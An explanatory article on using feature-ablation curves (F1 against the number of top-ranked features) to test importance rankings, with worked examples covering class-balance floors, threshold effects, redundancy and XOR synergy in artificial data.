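# Feature-ablation curves as a test of an importance ranking: F1 against the number of top-ranked features

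## What the curve measures and how it is drawn

A feature-ablation curve plots a classifier's performance against the number of input variables it uses, with the variables added in order of importance. The vertical axis is very often F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false positives and false negatives. Researchers draw the curve to check an importance ranking. They rank the variables by some score, then give a classifier the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. If performance climbs steeply and then levels off, papers usually present this as evidence that the ranking is sound and that a handful of variables account for most of the classifier's performance.

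A classifier assigns examples to classes using input variables called features, such as a gene's expression level, a pixel's value, or the presence of a word. In supervised learning, an algorithm (the learner) fits a rule (the model) that maps features to classes, using training examples whose classes are already known. The researcher then tests the model on held-out examples, which were not used in the fitting. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026) describe a typical case from astronomy. Their classifiers must separate the light flashes that gamma rays produce in the atmosphere from the far more numerous flashes of cosmic rays, using features such as the width and length of the flash in the camera image.

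### Precision, recall and F1

With two classes, the researcher calls one "positive", say tweets that mention fatigue. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the actual positives that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R). Suppose 10 tweets in 100 mention fatigue and the classifier flags 8 tweets, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is when the two differ. For example, recall of 1 with precision of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

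*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) gives an equivalent formula for F1 in counts, 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp, fp and fn are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so the 88 tweets that the classifier correctly labelled negative in the example have no effect on F1. For the same reason, F1 can change greatly if the researcher swaps which class counts as positive.

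### Where rankings come from

Feature importance has no agreed score. Slavkov, Petković and colleagues point out in *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* (2020) that every ranking algorithm has its own, usually implicit, definition of importance. The common algorithms work as follows.

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the features, and the size of a feature's coefficient can serve as its importance if the features share a scale. *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) describes two variants, ridge regression and LASSO, that penalize large coefficients during fitting. LASSO shrinks some coefficients to practically zero, so it selects features as well as ranking them.

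The tree-impurity score comes from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree splits the training examples on one feature at a time so that the resulting groups are less mixed in class. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from the splits that use it. Pagliaro and La Barbera warn that this score favors features with many possible split points and can overstate the importance of features that duplicate one another.

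Permutation importance is the drop in a fitted model's held-out score after the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the examples. It works for any kind of model. But when features are correlated, shuffling produces combinations that never occur in real data, and the model's errors on those can make the importance scores misleading.

SHAP values are based on cooperative game theory. For a single prediction, a feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already included, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Features are then ranked by their average absolute SHAP value over many examples.

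Filters such as the chi-square statistic are simpler still. They measure each feature's association with the label separately, without a model, so they miss features that are informative only in combination.

### The procedure

For a feature-addition curve with retraining, the steps are these:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Rank all the features, using the training part only.
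3. Keep the top k features, starting from k = 1, and drop the rest.
4. Train a new classifier on those k features.
5. Choose the decision threshold, the output value above which an example counts as positive, again without touching the test part.
6. Compute F1 on the test part and plot it against k.
7. Go on to the next k until all features are in, then repeat everything with several random splits and seeds.

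The order of the first two steps matters because a ranking computed with the test data gives the classifier an unfair advantage (selection leakage). Overschie therefore insists on splitting before any operation that uses the examples. The repeats matter too, because resampling, shuffling and the learner itself all introduce randomness, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) note. Their software package for measuring importance, *xplainfi*, warns users who compute confidence intervals from fewer than ten resampled datasets.

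A full curve needs one training run per feature for every split. Slavkov and colleagues reduce the number of runs by adding features in larger batches further down the ranking, where neighboring points on the curve barely differ. They also provide a natural comparison, a random-order baseline, which is the average performance of randomly chosen feature sets of size k. With 20 features there are already 184,756 different sets of ten, so in practice one averages over a sample of them.

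For a removal curve, the analyst removes the top k features and looks for a fall in F1. Slavkov and colleagues get the same information from "reverse feature addition", which starts with the bottom-ranked feature and works upward. With 20 features, the model built on the bottom 15 is the same model that remains after removing the top five. They interpret the forward curve as indicating where relevant features appear at the top of the ranking, and the reverse curve as indicating how far down they continue. In their sample plot, the relevant features lie between ranks 1 and 13. The forward curve alone could not have shown that they continue to rank 13, because it may flatten before all the useful features have been added.

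The procedure above trains a new model for each feature set. Masking takes less compute because it keeps the fitted model fixed and replaces the missing features with filler values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the two standard masking curves for a single input such as an image. The insertion curve starts with every feature masked and restores them from most to least important, recording at each step how close the model's output is to its output on the intact input. The deletion curve starts with the intact input and masks the most important features first. Neither curve needs a label, because both compare the model's output with its output on the intact input, whether or not that output is correct. An analyst can also mask features across a whole test set and compute F1.

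The experimenter must choose a filler for the masked features. Møller and colleagues report that deletion conventionally overwrites pixels with zeros and insertion starts from a blurred image, and that a third option is to draw random values that match the input's mean and variance. If both used the same filler, the two curves would be mirror images and the second would add no information. A masked input may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the curve's fall is due to that unfamiliarity rather than to lost information.

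Møller and colleagues also state that a single ranking can be the best at every k only if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. For example, if the best pair leaves out the best single feature, no ranking can be the best at both k = 1 and k = 2.

Recursive feature elimination produces a curve that looks just like an addition curve but tests the whole search instead of a single ranking. Overschie describes the method as ranking the features, removing the lowest, ranking those that remain, and repeating. A feature that scored poorly next to its near-duplicate can rise once the duplicate is removed. Because each point depends on a new ranking, a good curve does not show that the initial ranking, which is often the one published, is good.

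### Depression on Twitter, and the floor under F1

Mowery, Bryan and Conway (2017) drew an early example of the curve with F1 on the axis in *Feature Studies to Inform the Classification of Depressive Symptoms from Twitter Data*. They had 9,300 tweets with 9,473 annotations, and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of six classes, which ranged from "no evidence of depression" to single symptoms such as disturbed sleep. They started with almost 17,000 features, most of them single words, and dropped those that occurred only once, which left 5,761. They ranked these by chi-square and added them in steps of 5 percent. At each step, they trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the classes) and averaged F1 over five rounds, holding out a different fifth of the data each time.

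The number of features at which F1 peaked varied widely by class. Fatigue peaked at 288 features with an F1 of 72 out of 100, and depressed mood at 3,168 features with an F1 of only 39. Mowery and colleagues concluded that no single number of features suits all the classes, and that reduced feature sets can do about as well as the full one. They describe no random-order baseline, so the peaks don't show whether the chi-square order was better than another order.

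They also removed groups of features and retrained the model. Removing all the single words left 185 features and lowered F1 by 35 points for depressed mood, 43 for disturbed sleep and 3 for fatigue. Yet the addition curve for fatigue peaked at 288 features, and at least 103 of those must have been words, because only 185 features of any other kind existed. Other features could evidently replace the words (redundancy), which the addition curve did not show.

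Whether an F1 of 72 or 39 is good depends on how common the positive class is. A classifier that labels every example positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives p, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p). That is 0.18 when a tenth of the examples are positive, 0.67 when half are, and 0.95 when nine tenths are. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information can do no better on average. Such a classifier can't tell examples apart, so its expected F1 depends only on how many it labels positive. If it labels c examples positive and a examples are actually positive, its expected F1 is 2cp/(a+c), which increases with c and is highest when every example is labeled positive.

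Some authors compare against a baseline that is easier to beat. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, uses one that answers "positive" at random with probability equal to the share of positives, so its F1 equals that share. For a class with 19.23 percent positives, this baseline scores 0.19, whereas always answering "positive" would score 0.32.

Applying 2p/(1+p) to the class counts that Mowery and colleagues give puts their peaks in a different light:

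| Class | Positives out of 9,473 | F1 of always "positive" | Peak F1 | Features at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of depression | 6,829 | 84 | 87 | 864 |
| Evidence of depression | 2,644 | 44 | 59 | 1,728 |
| Depressive symptoms | 1,656 | 30 | 55 | 864 |
| Depressed mood | 1,010 | 19 | 39 | 3,168 |
| Fatigue or loss of energy | 427 | 9 | 72 | 288 |
| Disturbed sleep | 98 | 2 | 46 | 576 |

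The highest F1 in the table, 87 for "no evidence of depression", is the least impressive because it is only 3 points above what a classifier gets without using the tweets. The F1 of 46 for disturbed sleep is 44 points above what such a classifier gets for that label.

### How the threshold and the kind of F1 bend the curve

Mowery and colleagues report that with the top 1 percent of features, F1 for depressed mood was 13, below the 19 of a classifier that ignores its input. The classification threshold is probably the reason. They mention no tuning, and a support vector machine at its default threshold tends to label almost nothing positive when the class is rare and the features are weak.

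The choice of threshold generally affects the shape of the curve. If 10 percent of examples are positive, a calibrated classifier with no useful features outputs 0.1 for every example. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it predicts no positives and F1 is 0, but with a threshold tuned for F1, it labels every example positive and F1 is 0.18. Lipton and colleagues show that the best threshold for a calibrated classifier is half of the best F1 it can reach. The best threshold therefore changes along the curve, from 0.09 with no useful features to 0.40 where F1 reaches 0.8. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is correct only for a perfect classifier and is furthest from the best value when few features are used, where readers look for a steep rise in F1. Some of that rise can come from predictions crossing 0.5 for the first time.

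Tuning the classification threshold can change F1 by a large amount even when the features stay the same. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) includes an artificial dataset of 100,000 examples with few positives. On that dataset, the best classifier without threshold tuning reached an F1 of 58.0 percent, while tuning achieved the optimum of 67.5 percent.

The curve can use either binary F1, which measures performance on the positive class only, or macro F1, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Random guessing that matches the class proportions gives an F1 of p for the positive class and 1 − p for the negative class, so macro F1 is 0.5 whatever the class balance. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) generalizes this chance level to 1/n for n classes.

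If a dataset has 1,000 examples, 100 of them positive, and the final classifier finds 60 of the positives with 40 false alarms, binary F1 is 0.60, up from a floor of 0.18. If the researcher had called the common class positive, the same predictions would score 0.96, up from 0.95, and the curve would look flat from the first feature on. Macro F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.78. The same ranking and predictions can therefore give a steep, moderate or nearly flat curve, depending on which F1 is reported. Using macro F1 does not make curves from different datasets comparable. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that macro F1 still depends on the class balance, because precision does, and that a few errors on the common class can change it considerably when positives are rare.

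### What a ranking can be right about

Even a carefully drawn curve does not settle what it would mean for the ranking to be real. Burk and colleagues separate three possible targets of an importance analysis, which are the process that generated the data, the learner, and one fitted model. People easily confuse these targets, and a ranking that is right about one can be wrong about another.

A claim about the data is a claim that a feature carries information about the label in the population. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) divides such claims further. A doctor may want to know which biomarkers have any association with a disease, or whether measuring a particular biomarker still helps once all the others are known. A noisy copy of a good biomarker is associated with the disease but adds nothing once the original is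 known, so no single ranking can serve both purposes, even for claims about the data alone.

A claim about the learner is that an algorithm needs the feature to perform well when it trains on data of this kind. Whether it does varies with the algorithm. Pagliaro and La Barbera removed features one at a time and retrained two tree-based learners, a random forest and LightGBM, on the same simulated multi-telescope data. The width of the flash was the most important feature for the random forest, and removing it lowered their quality score by 1.44. Removing it from LightGBM lowered the score by 0.13, and the most important feature there was a distance measurement, with a loss of 1.02.

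A claim about a fitted model concerns reliance, meaning how much the output of this particular model depends on the feature. Ewald and colleagues show that a model can rely on a feature that has no association with the target. They generated data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, were nearly identical and unrelated to the target, and fitted a linear model with interactions. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. On ordinary data the two halves cancel, but shuffling x₁ alone makes the predictions worse, so permutation importance rates x₁ as important. This is a correct description of the model, because the model does use x₁.

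*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues from two experiments that which target matters depends on the purpose. The experiments compare two versions of Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP. The first version breaks the correlations between features and credits only what the model uses, while the second respects the correlations and spreads credit to related features. For a model of loan defaults, changing applicants' features in the order of the first version lowered the predicted risk much faster, which makes it the ranking a rejected applicant needs. A biologist needs the second version, which recovered more of the true genes at each position in the list when a simulated drug response depended on 40 genes out of 1,000.

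A retrained addition curve gives direct evidence about the data and the learner. Ewald and colleagues show that, for models that are optimal under squared-error or cross-entropy loss (two standard training objectives), if adding a feature to a set and refitting improves the expected loss, the feature carries information about the target beyond what the set already held. Each upward step in the curve is only an approximate version of this test, with the higher-ranked features as the set, because real models are not optimal, test sets are finite, and F1 is neither of those losses. A flat step is weaker evidence that a feature adds no information, since the feature can improve the predicted probabilities without pushing any example across the threshold.

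Even a steep retrained curve gives no direct evidence about the fitted model. Every point except the last comes from a different model, which was trained on fewer features and may have learned to use them differently. If a new detector trained on the top ten features does nearly as well as the original trained on 500, then ten features are enough for the task. The original detector may still be using the other 490, and checking this requires masking or shuffling its inputs.

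## A five-feature example worked by hand

With five artificial features, we can calculate every point on the curve exactly. The example has no sampling noise, selection leakage or badly tuned learner, so anything misleading about the curve comes from the method itself.

The label and all five features take the value "positive" or "negative", and half of the examples have a positive label. A1 matches the label 90 percent of the time, and A2 is an exact copy of A1. B matches the label 80 percent of the time, C 70 percent, and N is a coin flip. Each feature has the same error rate on positive and negative examples, and the errors of A1, B and C are independent. The importance ranking under test is A1, A2, B, C, N.

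F1 equals accuracy in this setting. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a and makes as many false positives as false negatives. On 100 examples, 50 of them positive, it makes 50a true positives, 50(1 − a) false negatives and 50(1 − a) false positives. F1 is then 100a/(100a + 100(1 − a)), which is a.

The classifier with the fewest errors weights each feature by its log-odds of being right. A1 is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.197. B's weight is ln 4 = 1.386, C's is ln(7/3) = 0.847, and N's is zero. The classifier adds the weights of the features with the value "positive", subtracts the weights of the others, and predicts positive if the total is above zero. A2 adds no weight when A1 is already included, because it provides the same evidence.

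### The curve, point by point

A1 alone gives an F1 of 0.900, and adding A2 cannot change that. Adding B doesn't change it either, because A1's weight is 2.197 and B's is only 1.386, so the classifier follows A1 whenever the two disagree.

Adding C raises F1 slightly, to 0.902. B and C have a combined weight of 2.233, just more than A1's 2.197, so the classifier now follows them when both disagree with A1. This happens on 11 percent of examples: B and C are right and A1 is wrong on 5.6 percent (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7), and the reverse is true on 5.4 percent (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3). F1 rises by the difference, 0.002. The test set would need about 110,000 examples for that gain to be twice its standard error, so it would not be noticeable in a real experiment.

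The reverse addition curve starts with N alone, at an F1 of 0.5. Adding C raises F1 to 0.7, and adding B raises it to 0.8, since B outweighs C whenever they disagree. Adding A2 raises it to 0.902, and adding A1 leaves it unchanged.

For the random-order baseline, the five single features average 0.760. Of the ten pairs, seven contain A1 or A2 and score 0.900, two score 0.800 and one scores 0.700, for an average of 0.860. The averages for larger sets are calculated the same way.

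| Number of features | Addition curve | Reverse addition curve | Average random set | Log loss on the addition curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.228 |

These F1 values assume a threshold of 0.5. A threshold tuned for F1 would raise the F1 of N alone to 0.67, by labeling everything positive, and the last two points of the addition curve to 0.906. It would leave the rest of that curve unchanged.

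The table also assumes that the learner counts the evidence from A1 and its copy, A2, only once. Naive Bayes, a common classifier that treats all features as independent, would count it twice, at 4.394, and B and C could never outweigh it. Its addition curve would stay at 0.900. Its reverse curve would reach 0.902 with A2 and then fall back to 0.900 when A1 was added, so the top-ranked feature would appear harmful.

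### Two reasons for one plateau

F1 stays at 0.900 at k = 2 because A2 is a duplicate, and at k = 3 because B's evidence, though real and independent, is too weak to overturn a decision.

The predicted probabilities do change when B is added. With A1 alone, the classifier gives a probability of 0.90 to whichever class A1 indicates. With B, that becomes 0.97 if B agrees and 0.69 if B disagrees. Both values stay above 0.5, so no prediction changes, but the classifier now separates its safe predictions from its doubtful ones. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, measures this improvement. It stays at 0.325 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) when A2 is added, because a duplicate adds no information, and falls to 0.252 when B is added. Log loss suits this purpose because, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Understanding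 Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, the reduction in log loss from a set of features equals the mutual information between those features and the label for the best possible classifier.

Suppose A2 were right 90 percent of the time and erred independently of A1 instead of copying it. F1 at k = 2 would still be 0.900, because the two features carry equal weight and the classifier can only guess when they disagree. But log loss would drop to 0.179, and adding B at k = 3 would break the ties and raise F1 to 0.954. F1 can therefore stay flat after the first feature whether the second is worthless or as good as the first.

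Features on a continuous scale are less prone to this. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) drew two features independently around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Using both features helps, even though they look redundant because either separates the classes equally well. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2, which works out to a rise in accuracy from 84 to 92 percent. The second feature adds nothing only when the two are perfectly correlated within each class.

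Plateaus in real data can come from redundancy, and sometimes there is evidence of redundancy besides the plateau itself. *Phase Transitions in Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Fiorentino, Monti and colleagues, 2026) reports curves for classifying proteins with two kinds of features. Physico-chemical features, which form strongly correlated blocks, gave a curve that rose and then leveled off. Structural features, which are only weakly correlated, gave one that rose smoothly over the whole range. The curves plotted AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC needs no threshold, so even weak evidence can change it. In the five-feature example, it stays at 0.900 when A2 is added and rises to 0.954 when B is added. A plateau in AUROC is therefore better evidence of redundancy than a plateau in F1.

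*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports an F1 plateau, with 88.92 percent for 25 of the 245 features and 88.13 percent for the full set, and describes it as consistent with redundancy. That reading is fair because the feature set was built with overlaps, such as the standard deviation and the variance of the same quantity. But the F1 values alone are equally consistent with the other 220 features all being like B.

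### How much of a steep rise belongs to the ranking

The addition curve reaches 0.900 after one feature, the steepest possible rise. But the random-order baseline reaches 0.860 after two features and 0.890 after three, so most of the curve's height comes from the data and would be there under almost any ranking. The ranking's lead over the average random set is 0.140 at k = 1, 0.040 at k = 2, and 0.010 or less after that, so only the first two points clearly separate this ranking from chance.

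Even those two are weaker evidence than they seem, because any order that starts with A1 or A2 stays within 0.002 of the published curve at every k. That covers 48 of the 120 possible orders. One of them, A1, N, A2, B, C, ranks pure noise second, yet it scores 0.900 for k = 1 to 4 and 0.902 at k = 5. The reverse curve shows the mistake. A good ranking should keep that curve low for as long as possible, but this order's first three values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.902, compared with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the correct ranking.

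*Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues, 2026) turns the random-order baseline into a standard procedure. The researchers draw 100 random rankings, compute the mean and standard deviation of performance at each k, and express a method's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the random mean. They applied this procedure to eight methods that choose features without using labels, on 23 datasets with up to 22,283 features. None of the methods was significantly better than random selection with any of five classifiers. Random runs varied most when few features were used, so a single random ranking would have been an unreliable baseline.

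In the five-feature example, the z-score is 0.9 at k = 1, 0.6 at k = 2 and 0.8 at k = 4. The lead at k = 4 is less than 0.001, and its z-score is this large only because almost all sets of four features perform alike. The z-score should therefore be reported with the raw gap.

Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, show how high the random baseline can be in practice. On 28 of 30 datasets, most of them measurements of gene expression, small random subsets of features matched the full set by a generous criterion, an AUROC within 5 percent of the full set's. For one lung cancer dataset, 20 random features out of 54,675 were enough. They also conclude that selected genes are no better than arbitrary ones, but their own comparison at equal size only partly supports this. On a leukemia dataset, 51 published genes reached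 an accuracy of 98.6 percent and 51 random genes reached 86 percent. On a dataset of many cancer types, 50 selected genes reached 95.6 percent and 50 random ones reached 87.2 percent. Combining several models trained on random genes narrowed both gaps. On the data with many cancer types, the combination reached 92.8 percent with 50 genes and 95.0 percent with 200, close to the selected genes. On the leukemia data, it stayed below the published genes. The result for many cancer types resembles the five-feature example, where the ranking beats chance at small k and loses its lead as k grows.

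The baseline is low when few features carry information. One of the two datasets where random subsets failed was Madelon, an artificial dataset with a few useful features among many noise features. Rajabinasab and colleagues also found their lowest random performance on Madelon. Adding 95 more noise features to the five-feature example has the same effect. The average single feature then scores 0.513 instead of 0.760, and only 19 percent of random sets of ten contain A1 or A2. The published curve would look the same, but it would now be strong evidence that the ranking had identified informative features.

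*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) runs a different test, comparing its ranking with rival rankings on simulated data with uncorrelated features. Classifiers trained on the top features of its own ranking made the fewest errors. This is a reasonable way to choose between rankings when features are uncorrelated, but it can mislead when some are duplicates. In the example, moving A2 from second place to fourth improves the curve, raising F1 to 0.902 at k = 3, although A2 predicts the label better than B or C.

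### Two models behind the same curve

Suppose one analyst's model uses only A1 and another's uses only A2. Both have an error rate of 0.1, and swapping A1 and A2 in the ranking leaves the addition curve unchanged at every k. The curve therefore can't show which of the two features a given model depends on.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a quantity that does distinguish them. "Model reliance" is a model's expected loss after one feature's values are scrambled, divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means no reliance. For the first analyst's model, scrambling A1 raises the error rate from 0.1 to 0.5, so its reliance on A1 is 5 and its reliance on A2 is 1. The second model has these two values reversed. A third model might follow the two features when they agree and guess when they don't. Since the features always agree in real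 data, it makes the same predictions as the other two models there, but its reliance on each feature is 3. Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range of reliance across all models that predict about equally well, which for A1 is 1 to 5.

Something similar happens with real genes, though they are seldom exact copies of each other. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumors from normal tissue, varying how strongly the fitting penalized large coefficients. The most and least penalized models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. HMGCS2 ranked among the 50 most important genes in 73 of 100 splits of the data for the strongly penalized models, and in none for the weakly penalized ones. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

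### Adding features in many random orders

A single order hides redundancy because whichever copy comes first is credited with the whole gain. Removing one feature at a time from the full set has the opposite fault of crediting neither copy. Removing either A1 or A2 alone leaves F1 at 0.902, whereas removing B or C lowers it by 0.002, so by this measure B and C matter more than the two best features. Covert and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant in such a study, however predictive they are.

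Averaging a feature's gain over all possible orders gives its Shapley value. With F1 starting at 0.5 for no features, the Shapley values are 0.134 for A1, 0.134 for A2, 0.084 for B, 0.051 for C and 0 for N. These values reproduce the ranking under test, so a sound and widely used method would put the duplicate second. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the minimum gain over the orders instead of the average. If a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, then a feature whose minimum is zero adds nothing once all the others are known.

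F1 breaks that condition because B adds nothing after A1 but adds 0.002 after A1 and C. With log loss, the condition holds in this example, and the minimum gains are 0 for A1, A2 and N, 0.067 for B and 0.025 for C. The method then correctly separates the weak evidence from the duplicates. But it also gives both duplicates a zero, and an analyst who dropped both would reduce F1 from 0.902 to 0.800.

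A zero for A1 doesn't show which feature can replace it. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, find a replacement by looking at features in pairs. In each trial, they add all the features in a random order, retrain after each addition and record how much each feature improved performance. For each pair, they plot every trial as a point, with one feature's gain on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, and color the point by which feature was added earlier.

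If the features are redundant, only the earlier one contributes, so the points of one color lie along the horizontal axis and those of the other along the vertical axis, forming an L. If the features are synergistic, meaning informative only in combination, the later one adds the gain, so the points also form an L but with the colors exchanged. Independent features should give two diffuse clouds whose shape does not depend on the order.

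Shamail and McWhite condense the plot into an L-score:

L = s₁ · s₂ · (h₁ − h₂)/2

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how close each color's cloud is to a straight line, with 1 for a perfect line. The orientations h₁ and h₂ are 1 for a horizontal cloud and −1 for a vertical one. The score ranges from −1 for perfect synergy to +1 for perfect redundancy, with 0 for independence. In the simulations, the score was strongly positive when one feature was a noisy cube of the other, and strongly negative when the target was the product of the two features. When the target was a product of three features, every pair scored about −0.7.

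A1 comes before A2 in 60 of the 120 possible orders, and A2's gain in F1 is then zero. In these 60 orders, A1's gain is 0.4 in the 30 where neither B nor C precedes it, and 0.2, 0.102 or 0.1 in ten orders each, depending on which of the two do. These points form a perfect horizontal line. The other 60 orders form the matching vertical line, so the L-score is 1 · 1 · (1 + 1)/2 = +1. This score identifies the plateau at k = 2 as a duplicate.

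Shamail and McWhite measured gains as reductions in mean squared error and say the method can be used with any metric. However, the L-score for A1 and B depends on which metric is used. Over the same 120 orders, it is about 0.89 with F1, which would mark two features with independent errors as near-duplicates. With log loss, it is about 0.07, close to the value for independence, while A1 and A2 still score +1.

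## Artificial data where the true ranking is known

The five-feature example used exact probabilities. In practice, an analyst must estimate both the ranking and the classifier's performance from a limited sample, which can blur the difference between a good ranking and a bad one. *An Evaluation Method for Feature Rankings* (Slavkov, 2012) tests how much of this difference the curves still show, using artificial datasets with a known order of relevant features. *Quantitative Score for Assessing the Quality of Feature Rankings* (Slavkov, Petković and colleagues, 2018) turns the distance between curves into a score, and Slavkov and colleagues (2020) reported which classifiers are suitable for drawing the curves. All three works measure accuracy instead of F1, but the two are equal when classes and errors are balanced, as in the five-feature example.

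### Features that are informative only in pairs

Each artificial dataset has 1,000 cases, a yes-or-no label and 100 yes-or-no features. In the dataset called "single", nine features are relevant. Three of them match the label 80 percent of the time, three 70 percent and three 60 percent. The other 91 are set at random, with yes and no equally likely.

The three features at each level follow the same recipe, but in the 2018 paper each has its own random errors, so a second one adds new evidence, unlike A2 in the five-feature example. A majority vote of three independent 80 percent features gives an accuracy of 0.896, while three exact duplicates would still give 0.80. The best possible use of all nine features gives 0.923. These datasets therefore don't test how the curves behave when features duplicate one another exactly.

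The dataset called "pair" has 18 relevant features in nine pairs. Each pair is connected to the label through XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1:

| First feature | Second feature | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither feature alone gives any information about the XOR. Whichever value a feature takes, XOR is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. Together the two features determine the answer, which makes XOR an extreme case of synergy. In the artificial data, the XOR of a pair matches the label 80, 70 or 60 percent of the time, with three pairs at each level. A third dataset, "combined", contains the nine single features and the nine pairs, which make 27 relevant features, plus 73 coin flips.

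The true ranking orders features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Each member of an XOR pair gets half of the pair's total. If the label is balanced, a single feature that matches it 80 percent of the time gets 0.278 bits, and each member of an 80 percent pair gets 0.139. A 70 percent single feature gets 0.119 bits, and each member of a 70 percent pair gets 0.059.

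In 2018, Slavkov and colleagues acknowledged that this order may not produce the best possible curve. One reason is that the six members of the three strongest pairs have the same score, so a "true" ranking may list one member of each pair before any of their partners. The forward curve would then stay flat for three features, although all three are relevant.

Slavkov justifies the method by counting relevant features. In the combined data, the top ten features in the true ranking are all relevant and the bottom ten are all irrelevant, while ten random features include 2.7 relevant ones on average. The forward curve of a good ranking should therefore be above the random-order baseline and its reverse curve below it.

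With XOR, however, the number of relevant features is a poor guide to performance, because a classifier can have several and still do no better than guessing. Fifty random features from the pair data include nine relevant ones on average, but only 2.2 complete pairs. Ten include 1.8 relevant ones and 0.08 complete pairs.

### Adding noise to the true ranking

To produce rankings of known quality, Slavkov took the true ranking, replaced the relevance scores of a random share of the features with random numbers, and sorted the features again. Slavkov generated 100 rankings for each share (5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 100 percent) and averaged their curves. In 2020, Slavkov and colleagues scored every feature set with ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the cases in turn after training on the other nine tenths. Each point on an averaged curve therefore required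 10,000 trained models.

Both curves moved steadily from those of the true ranking toward the random-order baseline as the noise increased. The 2018 paper measures this with a curve gap. It takes the amount by which the noisy forward curve falls below the true one, and the amount by which the noisy reverse curve rises above the true one, and averages these over all k. It compares the gap with the distance between the rankings themselves, which is 0 for identical rankings and about 1 for unrelated ones (one minus their Spearman correlation). For the combined data, the results were:

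| Share of scores randomized | Distance between rankings | Curve gap (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.171 | 0.020 |
| 15% | 0.252 | 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.320 | 0.037 |
| 30% | 0.432 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 0.652 | 0.117 |
| 100% | 1.048 | 0.223 |

The two measures have a correlation of 0.992, and Slavkov and colleagues conclude from this that the curves can quantify the difference between rankings. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two columns that rise steadily over seven rows will correlate strongly. The size of the gap matters more to someone with a single ranking to check. At 5 percent noise, the gap is 0.009, about the same as the standard error of an accuracy of 0.9 measured on 1,000 cases. The researchers could detect it because they averaged over 100 rankings. The gap for a half-random ranking is 13 times as large and much easier to detect.

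Slavkov and colleagues point out that only the reverse curves proved that all the noisy rankings had misplaced relevant features, because accuracy in those curves changed considerably near the 100th rank. The forward curve has already flattened by that rank. In the reverse curve, a relevant feature at rank 97 is added to a classifier that has only noise features, so accuracy can rise immediately. However, a member of an XOR pair affects neither curve until its partner is included.

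### The scoring classifier

Random noise is easier to study than the mistakes that real ranking methods make. The 2020 study therefore also applied four ranking methods to the combined data:

- Information gain scores each feature separately by its mutual information with the label.
- SVM-RFE is recursive feature elimination with a linear support vector machine (SVM).
- ReliefF compares each case with its nearest neighbors, and credits features that differ between neighbors of different classes but agree within a class.
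- Random forest importance comes from an ensemble of 100 decision trees.

ReliefF and the random forest put most of the relevant features near the top. Information gain and SVM-RFE found the nine single features but scattered the XOR features through the rest of the list, because both methods look for effects that a feature has by itself. This gave the researchers two good rankings and two bad ones. They then drew the curves with five different classifiers to see which would separate the good rankings from the bad:

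| Scoring classifier | Forward curves separate the rankings | Reverse curves separate the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | No | No |
| Decision tree | No | Yes, but the curves are erratic |
| Random forest | No | Yes |
| SVM with a quadratic kernel | Yes | Yes |
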